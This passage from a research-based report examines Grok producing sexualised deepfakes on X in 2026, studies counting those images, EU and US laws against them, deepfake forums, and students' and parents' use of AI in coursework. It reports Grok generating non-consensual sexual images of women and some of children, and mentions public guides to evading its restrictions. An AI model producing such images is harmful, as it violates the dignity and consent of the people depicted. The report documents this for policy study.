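The change saved effort and made the practice visible. Unlike someone using a nudification app in private, a user who asked Grok for a sexual deepfake showed everyone reading the thread that the tool worked, how to ask, and that people who asked faced no obvious consequences. Readers could form a descriptive norm from this, much as visitors to a littered car park learned that people there drop litter.

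Users could also form an idea of what X approved of, since its own chatbot supplied the pictures and its owner, Elon Musk, joked about them. Masnick and Bode, of the technology blog Techdirt, report that Musk responded "perfect" when Grok put his head on a bikini picture. Musk was making fun of himself, so that picture raised no problem of consent, but it drew a lot of attention to what Grok would do.

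Most mentions of Grok appeared under other people's posts. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 of them from 25 December to 1 January for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. About 95 per cent were replies, and 97.5 per cent of those replies were to somebody else's post. These figures cover every kind of request, at least a quarter of which were for images. They suggest that a woman's own followers would often have been among the first to see an altered picture of her.

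The fourteenfold rise in images was measured, but the idea that people were copying one another is an inference, because none of these studies tracked whether users became more likely to request a sexualised image after seeing one. Many people may already have wanted such images and requested them once they were free and easy to get, and that kind of surge doesn't need a critical mass.

The Center counted 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January. If its total is comparable with the *New York Times* figure, Grok posted very roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December and nearly 500,000 a day after that. The editing feature was available throughout, so something besides convenience probably contributed to the second jump. Musk's post is an obvious candidate, but the trend was already spreading and might have grown as quickly without it. Press coverage also made more people aware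 of the trend.

Bouchaud also found a case that looks like imitation. Under one teenager's post, users asked Grok for a string of degrading or sexual versions of the teenager's picture, and Grok produced them. The users may have been encouraging one another, or each may have had the idea independently.

Answering this question would require X's records of what each user saw before making a request. Researchers have struggled to get even more limited data. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for public data to study Grok's risks, and X refused. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, says X also blocked its work on AI-generated sexual images.

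### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues took their total of 4.4 million Grok posts from a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find images of women and one to judge whether images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

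The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from its total of 4.6 million and used an AI tool to sort them. It classed 65 per cent as sexualised, which implies about three million images. Its definition covered men and children as well as women, and included any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, from which the Center estimated a total of about 23,000. Because that estimate rests on so few images, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through sampling error alone.

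Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, from 19 February to 27 March, after X had introduced its restrictions. They used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times and collected about two million conversations. In 50,041 of these, Grok had posted an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and received one. One researcher reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the figure to 2.94 per cent.

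| Study | Period | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 20,000 images | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | 525,000 images | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 20,000 images | 65% |
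| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Explicit requests for sexual images of real people that Grok fulfilled | 50,041 conversations | About 3% |

The figures of 65 and 3 rest on different definitions, so the gap between them does not show that the problem had almost disappeared. If a woman posts a photograph of herself in a swimsuit and asks Grok to brighten the sky, the result could count as sexualised under the Center's definition because of the swimsuit, but Fontana and colleagues would leave it out. The Center did not examine the requests, so it cannot say how many of its three million images were made without consent, and its total is not a count of sexual deepfakes.

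The later figure is also incomplete, because Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. Even if all of these had contained a sexual deepfake, the share would still be just under 6 per cent. The total number cannot be worked out from the share alone, since it also depends on how many images Grok was making. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the practice grew or declined.

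### What condemnation achieved

The people making the requests had little reason to fear reproach. Bouchaud studied accounts that had asked Grok for images, sexual or otherwise, and found that only 30 per cent of their profile pictures showed a face and only 27 per cent of their usernames included a first name. Unlike a member of a course chat, someone without a recognisable name or face could insult a stranger and never meet her or her friends.

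Witnesses could avoid a confrontation by reporting the images privately, but this may not have helped much either. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported pictures on X as non-consensual nudity. X removed none of them within three weeks, although it promptly removed pictures the researchers reported for breach of copyright. Reporting may have worked no better in January 2026.

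The published totals cover the whole nine or eleven days, so they can't show whether requests slowed as criticism grew. But Grok still posted millions of images while the criticism was under way. The clearest effect of the condemnation was on X, which the Center says responded by restricting the feature to paying users. Regulators were applying pressure in the same fortnight, so it is impossible to say what public anger would have achieved alone.

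Paying users made 22 per cent of Grok's images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*. The report criticises X for charging for the ability to make such images instead of removing it.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) offers the fairest comparison over time because it follows up the group's own earlier measurement. Around half of the images in the first sample showed people in minimal clothing, compared with fewer than a tenth on 13 and 14 January. The payment rule could have caused some of this fall if paying users were warier of making such requests from accounts linked to their bank cards. But a change in what Grok would produce seems a more likely cause of such a large drop, and AI Forensics also attributes it to this.

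### What persisted

Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok largely stopped putting women in bikinis on X but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction also did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could make sexual images in private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Some of the misuse had therefore become harder for the public to see, which would reduce its influence on other users but not the harm to the people depicted.

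On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

Fontana and colleagues found sexual deepfakes throughout their five weeks of data from February and March, usually in a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations. About 81 per cent of the people depicted appeared to be women. Roughly a quarter were classified as private individuals, though the AI model that sorted people by public role was right only about half the time.

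The confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 who had made more than one such request accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each. The sample included only some of Grok's conversations, so the real number of repeat requesters was probably higher. People who keep doing this for weeks after worldwide condemnation are unlikely to stop because of more criticism. X, however, could identify and suspend them, which would have removed more than half of the cases in the sample.

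In June a *Wired* investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, along with public guides to getting round the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material, as Hutchinson notes in *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

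Lawsuits now dispute who is responsible for the images. In *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. It was the company's first case of this kind, and xAI also faces lawsuits that hold it responsible. Masnick and Bode write that police have also arrested several people for using Grok to make such material, in some cases after X reported them.

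### The European Union's investigation and ban

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not announced an outcome by early December. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although the chatbot was part of the platform or closely tied to it. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Rules that rely on a company to report its own risks are weak if the company can choose which products to leave out.

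The EU meanwhile added a ban on "nudification" systems to its AI Act, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers apps that advertise the service and also companies that put an AI system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). A general chatbot such as Grok could therefore fall under it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives abuse detection as an example of an adequate safeguard. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

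*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban covers AI systems that produce lifelike pictures, video or sound depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicting that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Under that wording, an ordinary bikini picture of an adult may be legal to generate, although pictures of people in bikinis made up much of what Grok posted in January. The main restraints on them would then be informal disapproval and whatever rules the platforms set.

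A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, and the Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are the best approach when regulators have not yet vigorously enforced the existing ones.

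## The deepfake forums after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

People who asked Grok for sexual deepfakes on X did so in front of many users who objected. Some online forums have whole sections for such pictures, where people go to see them, make them or have them made. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) cites surveys in which people in several countries overwhelmingly condemned making and sharing these images. Forum members probably know this. The Princeton students had misjudged what their own classmates thought, so learning the truth could change their behaviour. But forum members care what other members think, and other members approve.

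Dissent doesn't build up on a forum as it might in a class, because members who come to dislike what happens there can stop visiting, leaving the people who never minded. A student who comes to dislike what happens in a course chat still has to sit in class with the others.

### How the forums work

These forums have their own norms. On a site that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call Website A, the deepfake section accepts only pictures of adults who meet one of several tests of fame. Members can feel that they respect limits while ignoring the consent of every woman they depict. On a large anonymous message board in the same study, most requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

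Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied another section of that message board and six communities on a mainstream discussion site from June to November 2025. They sorted posts by purpose, such as sharing or requesting pictures, teaching, chatting or advertising. Members praise one another's pictures, fulfil requests and help beginners who get stuck. Members who teach seem especially important, because Medeiros and colleagues link them to 56 per cent of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator.

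Few contributors to the message board could turn praise into a lasting reputation, because only 391 users posted under a name and they wrote about 4 per cent of its 282,154 comments. Money plays a larger part on the mainstream site, where many posts promote commercial nudification tools. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that names financial gain as one of the main motives for making sexual deepfakes, but they also found many people fulfilling requests for no obvious payment. Neither study shows how many contributors would stop if the praise or the money disappeared.

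### What the Act prohibits and requires

Medeiros and colleagues found that many of the forum members they observed knew about the laws against sexual deepfakes and were unconcerned. The main American law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions, which took effect immediately according to the legal technology site ComplexDiscovery, make it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent. They cover both real pictures and "digital forgeries", including those made with AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*.

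For a forgery of an adult, the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* lists further conditions: the person must be identifiable and appear in a sexually explicit way, the picture must not be a matter of public concern, and the poster must have intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, with higher penalties when the victim is a minor.

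The crime is publishing a fake or threatening to publish one. The Act does not appear to cover someone who makes a fake and keeps it, or someone who only teaches others how to make one. Medeiros and colleagues criticise existing laws for overlooking the people who supply tools and instructions.

The Act also gave platforms a year, until 19 May 2026, to start letting people request the removal of non-consensual intimate images of themselves. This duty covers any public website or app that mainly hosts users' content or regularly publishes such images. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Platforms face no liability under the Act for removing a lawful image in good faith, so they have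 a strong reason to remove anything doubtful.

According to the law firm Orrick's briefing *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid removal request needs a signature, enough information to locate the picture, a short statement that the requester believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, and contact details. Only the person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them, can make the request. A classmate who finds a deepfake therefore can't trigger the 48-hour deadline alone. She has to tell the woman in the picture, which may be harder than pressing a report button.

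A legal duty can make a large difference to how a platform treats a report. In a 2024 experiment, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half for copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images in the copyright half within 25 hours but did not act on the nudity reports. The most likely explanation is that American copyright law already exposed platforms to lawsuits if they ignored a valid notice, while the nudity reports relied on X's own policy, although X may also have had a better organised copyright team. The experiment was small and covered one platform, but repeating it now would directly test the Act's removal duty.

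### Two shocks in one week

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied an earlier moment, when the Act was about to become law. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and Trump had already indicated he would sign it. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. It said a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. It is unknown whether the provider was reacting to the vote.

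Posting on other sites should have fallen if the law and the closure frightened people, and risen if people moved there. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on Website A, on the message board's section for adult requests and on Website B, a large site where users upload sexual images and tag them by category. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the message board, 86 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake, judging by the text alone.

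Traffic on any site rises and falls for many reasons, so simply comparing the months before and after the two events would be misleading. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened without the events, known as a *counterfactual*. They used a method called *synthetic control*, which based the estimate on sections of the same site that the events should not have affected, such as those for ordinary pornography.

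Suppose that in two consecutive weeks before the vote, a deepfake section had 100 and then 120 posts, one ordinary section had 80 and then 100, and another had 160 and then 180. A mixture of 75 per cent of the first ordinary section and 25 per cent of the second gives exactly 100 and 120. A computer searches for the mixture that best fits all the weeks before the vote, and the same mixture is used to estimate the deepfake section's posts in the weeks after it. If the two ordinary sections later have 100 and 200 posts, the estimate is 125. If the deepfake section actually has 160, the gap is 35.

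A gap could still arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the law had targeted it. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the vote by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means that a section followed its mixture closely before the vote and departed from it afterwards. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of the 27 sections, the probability that it came first by chance is about 1 in 27, or 3.7 per cent.

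| Section | What was counted | Average weekly gap | Rank of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
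| Message board, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Newly active contributors are people who had not posted in the previous two months. Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the study, so a gap of 737 is about half the weekly average. The gap on the message board is about a third of its own weekly average, and the gap for AI-generated posts on Website B is about a tenth.

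Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that activity stayed at or above the counterfactual on all three sites. The exception is the "Celebrities" category on Website B, where activity fell below it by no more than chance could explain. They conclude that people moved to other sites and that the law did not deter them. They cite a precedent from 2018, when Congress passed two bills against online sex trafficking and two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks. Within months, advertisements had increased on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake community.

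### How much the forum study can show

The study is good evidence that neither the vote nor the closure caused a general retreat. It is weaker evidence that the Act increased activity, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sometimes say it did. The vote and the closure came a week apart, so weekly data can't separate their effects. People who had lost their usual site would have needed another one even if Congress hadn't voted.

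Posting on Website A also began to exceed its counterfactual in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Users may have been anticipating the law or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to assess their risks of illegal content by 16 March. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the calculation with 16 March as the starting date and got a similar gap of 763 posts a week. This confirms that posting rose but doesn't identify the cause.

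The message board was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its traffic was still recovering when the House voted. It has only ten sections to compare, so a given section would rank first by chance one time in ten. Users choose their own tags on Website B, and some may have switched from "Celebrities" or "Fakes" to "AI-generated", which would shift the counts without any change in what people posted.

Interest in AI images of every kind may also have been growing in 2025, and the comparison sections, which are for ordinary photographs, would not reflect that growth. Part of the gap could therefore come from a trend that would have continued with or without the Act. This matters most on Website B, where the "AI-generated" tag can be applied to pictures that don't show a real person.

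The study also leaves out the activity that disappeared with MrDeepfakes. Using an earlier count, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro put that site's total at 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of about 130 a week. The gap on Website A alone is more than five times that average, which suggests that total posting did not fall. But MrDeepfakes may have been much busier by the end, and post counts don't show how many viewers it lost.

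Finally, the data end on 30 September 2025, nearly eight months before platforms had to remove anything. They cover about the first 19 weeks of the criminal ban, before any court had convicted anyone under it. Forum members at that time knew of the new law but had little reason to expect it to affect them.

The removal duty will probably work very differently on the three sites. Website A offered no way to request removal, ignored copyright notices and seemed to run on infrastructure linked to Belize. Website B published contact details and a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it said it would not host. The message board explained how to request removal under the Act, but its posts vanished within days, often before anyone could act on a complaint.

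### Convictions, seizures and warning letters

The first conviction under the Act came on 7 April 2026, before the removal duty began. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*, a 37-year-old Ohio man had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and had sent a fake sexual video of one of them to her co-workers. He had also made sexual images of boys from his community. He received 15 years in prison in September, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The sentence also covers cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, so it is a poor guide to what a forum contributor would face for a deepfake alone.

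The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* describes two arrests on 20 May 2026. It alleges that one man had published at least 360 albums of sexual deepfakes since the ban took effect, depicting about 90 women and viewed millions of times. The other allegedly published about 113 albums of some 50 women, including women who were not public figures. Neither man had been convicted at the time of the announcement. If the allegations are true, both kept posting for a year after it became a crime.

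In June the authorities used the Act for the first time to seize website addresses. The two addresses led to hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, including politicians, athletes and journalists. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice. In October the FBI seized two more sites and French authorities arrested a 25-year-old, according to CyberScoop's *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (2026). Those sites mainly sold child sexual abuse material and stolen images, along with some deepfakes. American investigators had known about them since 2024. Seizing a site can take a long time after it is discovered, particularly when several countries are involved.

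The FTC wrote to 15 large technology companies, including X, shortly before the removal duty took effect. On 20 May it warned 12 companies offering nudification tools that they appeared to be breaking the law, because they gave victims no way to request removal. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report any platform that missed the 48-hour deadline. The FTC does not appear to have sued or fined anyone under the Act as of early December.

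Court Watch, a publication that follows court records, identified three successful prosecutions involving nudified or otherwise manipulated images, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Each offender had targeted several women. Court Watch doubts that the Act will do as much about isolated cases, such as a man who makes one fake of an ex-girlfriend or classmate, because federal prosecutors have limited time and can more easily choose cases with many victims.

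The announcements give numbers of arrests and seized sites, which don't measure how much people post. When MrDeepfakes closed, for example, its contributors had other places to go. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's method could test the new measures if someone extended the data past May 2026. Website A would be the harder test. Its operators had ignored removal requests, so any effect there would have to come from fear of prosecution or the loss of a service provider. Medeiros and colleagues see promise in pressure through service providers. They judge that a large public library of AI image models acted effectively when it restricted models that imitate real people, which makes the pictures harder to produce whatever forum members think of them.

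## Students, parents and AI in coursework

Most students use AI for coursework and many teachers allow it, yet students often hide their use from one another, unlike members of a deepfake forum, who openly do what most people outside it condemn. Students therefore have to guess what their classmates do, and several research teams have tested how accurate those guesses are.

Whether a particular use counts as misuse depends on the course. Few people object when a student asks a chatbot to explain a theorem, and most object when a student hands in an essay the chatbot wrote, but people disagree about many uses in between. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont, which leaves AI rules to departments and individual teachers. Nineteen per cent said the rules in their courses were unclear. Campos and Singleton (2026)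 found in a national survey of American school principals that policies, teacher training and guidance in schools had also lagged behind the use of AI.

### Do students misjudge one another?

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 University of Chicago students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60 per cent said they used it themselves, but the students' estimate for their peers was about 90 per cent. Alex Imas writes in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the typical student thought others used AI four or five days a week, while students' most common answer about their own use was zero or one.

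Ling and colleagues believe that students understated their own use. People who are embarrassed to admit to something may still describe it freely in others, so researchers sometimes ask about other people to learn about the respondent. To check this interpretation, the team asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap between what students reported about themselves and about others. They mostly said that students didn't want to admit to using AI because it would make them look lazy or unable to work independently. One suggested that students feared expulsion. Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90 per cent, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on students' laptops when he walks through his classes.

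The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, describes another possibility, that students overestimate how much their peers use AI. They hear classmates talking about ChatGPT, see it on screens, and conclude that everyone relies on it. One of the 98 undergraduates thought a few heavy users had created this impression. Students at Princeton misjudged their classmates' comfort with drinking for much the same reason.

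The follow-up survey can't settle whether the lower figure reflects concealment, because its answers are students' guesses about other people's motives. Participants in the seizure experiment misjudged even their own motives, saying that the other witnesses hadn't affected them. A student who already believes that everyone uses AI will naturally explain the lower figure as concealment.

The wording of the question may also have produced part of the gap. According to the Hechinger Report, 90 per cent of students said they believed that the average student used AI. If 60 per cent of students use it, the average student is a user, so everyone could answer honestly and correctly and the two figures would still differ. The gap in frequency is harder to explain this way.

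Contractor and Reyes asked 474 Middlebury students what percentage of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. The average guess was 64.5 per cent. Of the same students, 62.0 per cent said they used AI at least a few times a month, so they seem to have estimated their peers' use quite accurately.

How accurately students guessed the share of their peers who use AI regularly depends on what they took "regularly" to mean. Across the whole sample, 83 per cent of students used AI at all, 59 per cent used it at least a few times a month and 37 per cent used it at least a few times a week. The average guess was well over 20 points too high if "regularly" meant a few times a week, but too low if it meant any use. Individual guesses also varied widely, so many students were wrong even if the average was right.

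Questions about particular behaviours leave less room for interpretation. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,201 undergraduates and 332 incoming students at Dartmouth College, and 1,003 students at other American colleges. Dartmouth (2026) has published results for the national sample, and Contractor and Reyes report some for the Dartmouth undergraduates.

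| Survey | Behaviour | Students themselves | Their peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Using AI | 60% | 90% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Using AI at least a few times a month (self) or regularly (peers) | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| Dartmouth undergraduates | Often using AI to explain difficult concepts | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| Dartmouth undergraduates | Using AI to draft essays | 17.0% | 63.4% |
| National sample | Copying and pasting AI text with little editing | 8% | 50% |
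| National sample | Using AI to find answers to problem sets | 11% | 49% |

The gap between what students do and what they think their peers do is small for uses that few people would criticise and large for uses that look like cheating. The wording of the questions can't explain this. If only 8 per cent of students copy and paste, the average student doesn't, so the half of the sample who think their peers do are wrong.

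This pattern would appear if students hid their own copying or overestimated their classmates'. Students have more reason to lie about copying an essay than about asking for an explanation. They also copy in private, so their classmates have little evidence of it except rumour. The survey asked about peers first, which may have encouraged students to present themselves as the exception.

Students might also misjudge what others approve of. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) describes a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 761 more. Participants consistently underestimated how favourably others viewed AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves. This finding about the injunctive norm (what others approve of) doesn't contradict the American surveys, which concern the descriptive norm (what others do). A student could believe both that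 most classmates use AI and that they would think less of her for using it. The research was about attitudes to AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence about coursework.

### Counting cheaters without asking for a confession

Researchers can reduce concealment with a *list experiment*. Suppose a university randomly divides 1,000 students into two groups of 500. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have missed a lecture this term". The other sees those four and a fifth, "I have handed in work that AI wrote when the rules forbade it." Each student reports how many of the statements are true, but not which ones.

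If the first group's answers average 2.10 and the second group's average 2.28, the extra statement must be true of about 18 per cent of students (2.28 − 2.10 = 0.18). A student who answers "three" admits nothing, because nobody can tell which three statements she means. Only a student who answers "five" reveals that the extra statement is true of her, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

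This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because the answers also vary for reasons unrelated to cheating. If their standard deviation is about 1, the margin of error in this example is 12 percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 30 per cent.

In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates, which indicated that almost three times as many had cheated with AI as admitted it when asked directly. They surveyed nearly 1,400 students in May 2023, according to the newsletter The Cheat Sheet.

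If the American students hid their copying to the same degree, the true share would be about 24 per cent instead of 8. That is still a minority, which suggests that students both conceal copying and overestimate how common it is. The calculation is rough because Nguyen and Goto studied a different country, only six months after ChatGPT appeared.

The largest study of cheating with AI, which *Science* published in May 2026, also used an indirect method. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues analysed answers from more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities. About two thirds of the students used generative AI, and at least 9 per cent of those users, or about 6 per cent of all the students, had used it to cheat.

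Among students who used AI daily, 26 per cent cheated, compared with 7 per cent of those who used it monthly. Chirikov says the survey can't show whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more often.

Chirikov considers the 9 per cent figure conservative. An indirect question makes it easier to be honest, but students who don't realise that their use of AI broke the rules won't count it. The survey also dates from spring 2024, when AI tools were much less capable, and he says it already feels like it comes from "a past life".

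In another survey designed to reduce embarrassment, which Contractor and Reyes cite, Reiter and colleagues estimated that 16 per cent of university students had used AI in an exam or assignment without saying so, while 69 per cent had used it for university tasks. Both studies found that far fewer students cheated with AI than used it, so a student who assumes that everyone using ChatGPT is cheating will overestimate how common cheating is.

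### Shame and concealment

In *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities between July and November 2025. They had other undergraduates conduct the interviews to make a sensitive subject easier to discuss. Nearly all the students used AI weekly or daily, and most concealed it. They closed the tab as soon as they had an answer, switched windows when a professor walked past or turned down their screen brightness. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly, but many of the eight told nobody else.

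The students had reason to expect their peers to reproach them. One felt "caught red-handed" when a woman in the next seat noticed the AI tool and asked about it. Another said she avoided using ChatGPT in front of strangers because she judged classmates who had it open. In one class, students shamed their teacher for using AI to come up with ideas.

Hamilton and colleagues distinguish guilt, which concerns an act and tends to make people put things right, from shame, which concerns the whole person and tends to make them withdraw or hide. The students described both but mostly kept using AI. Some compared it to an addiction.

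These interviews suggest that informal sanctions can make a behaviour less visible without making it less common. They were also poorly targeted. One student felt bad about asking only for an example problem, and some criticised themselves for uses their courses allowed. When students face contempt for both permitted and forbidden uses, they have less to gain socially by keeping to the permitted ones.

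Students who hide their AI use also keep nervous classmates from learning that others use it, while complaints about AI are easy to hear. This could explain why people underestimate how favourably others view the technology. But 19 volunteers, nearly all in computing, can't show how common shame is, and students in other subjects may feel differently.

Imas blames mixed messages from teachers, some of whom encourage AI use while others threaten harsh penalties for it. He expects the shame to fade, as it did for calculators, once teachers decide where students may use AI and design courses that prevent its use elsewhere. Alex Kale, who worked on the same study, says in a University of Chicago article that students feel they need AI to keep up, but people around them treat using it as wrong.

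### What parents would pay to keep up

The fear of falling behind can make people adopt AI even when they wish nobody would. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) measured this fear in about 2,000 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in the United States, Canada and Britain. A revised version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

The researchers asked parents the most they would pay for their teenager to have a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, which normally cost 60 dollars. Parents answered for four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. For one parent in a hundred, the researchers would act on the answer for the situation closest to the actual share.

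For the chosen parents, a computer drew a random sum of money. Those who had named a higher price than that sum received the subscription, and the others received the money. This gives parents a reason to say honestly what the subscription is worth to them. A parent might value it at 20 dollars, for example. If she claims 30 and the computer draws 25, she gets the subscription instead of 25 dollars. If she claims 10 and the computer draws 15, she gets 15 dollars instead of the subscription. Only parents who showed that they understood the procedure could continue, and about half did.

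In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, the average price parents would pay for the AI subscription rose by 1.83 dollars for every ten-point increase in the percentage of other teenagers using AI. As that percentage went from 20 to 80, the price rose by about 11 dollars, or more than 60 per cent. The average at 20 per cent must therefore have been around 18 dollars, so parents wanted the subscription for other reasons too.

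Every parent read that AI improves students' performance in writing and language while they are using it. Roughly half, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which high school students practised with AI for a semester and then did nearly 20 per cent worse on a test without it. This moved those parents from thinking that AI improved quantitative skills to thinking that it damaged them, but they were willing to pay almost exactly as much as before, and that amount still rose with other teenagers' use.

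The warning increased the share of parents who said they would prefer that no student could use AI and that students learned as they used to, from 44 per cent among those who hadn't read it to 57 per cent among those who had.

In two further experiments, one with 200 parents and one with 674, Bursztyn and colleagues found no sign that parents thought better of AI or wanted a ban less after hearing that many teenagers used it. Both effects would be expected if parents had been willing to pay more simply because they took popularity as a sign of quality. When asked why they let their own child use AI, about a fifth of the parents who wanted a ban said the child would otherwise fall behind, which was the most common type of answer.

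One limit of these results is that each parent answered for all four situations side by side, so some may have felt that their answers ought to differ. In a second experiment with 999 parents, where nobody read about the short-term benefits of AI, the warning reduced demand somewhat more than in the first. Parents' fears may depend on how heavily schools and companies advertise those benefits. The payments also measure parents' choices, but teenagers can use free AI tools without asking anyone.

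### Why correcting beliefs doesn't help

Parents can dislike the outcome of their own choices even when nobody is mistaken. For example, suppose Anna and Ben each have a child in the same class. If only one child uses AI, that child gets ahead and the other falls behind, so the first child's parent gains 3 points and the other parent loses 5. If both children use AI, or neither does, nobody gets ahead. Any child who uses AI also learns less, and the parents believe this harm takes away 1 point before they read about the risks and 2 points afterwards. The table gives Anna's score, and Ben's is the same with the roles reversed.

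| Anna's choice | If Ben refuses AI | If Ben allows AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse AI | 0 | −5 |
| Allow AI, believing the harm is 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
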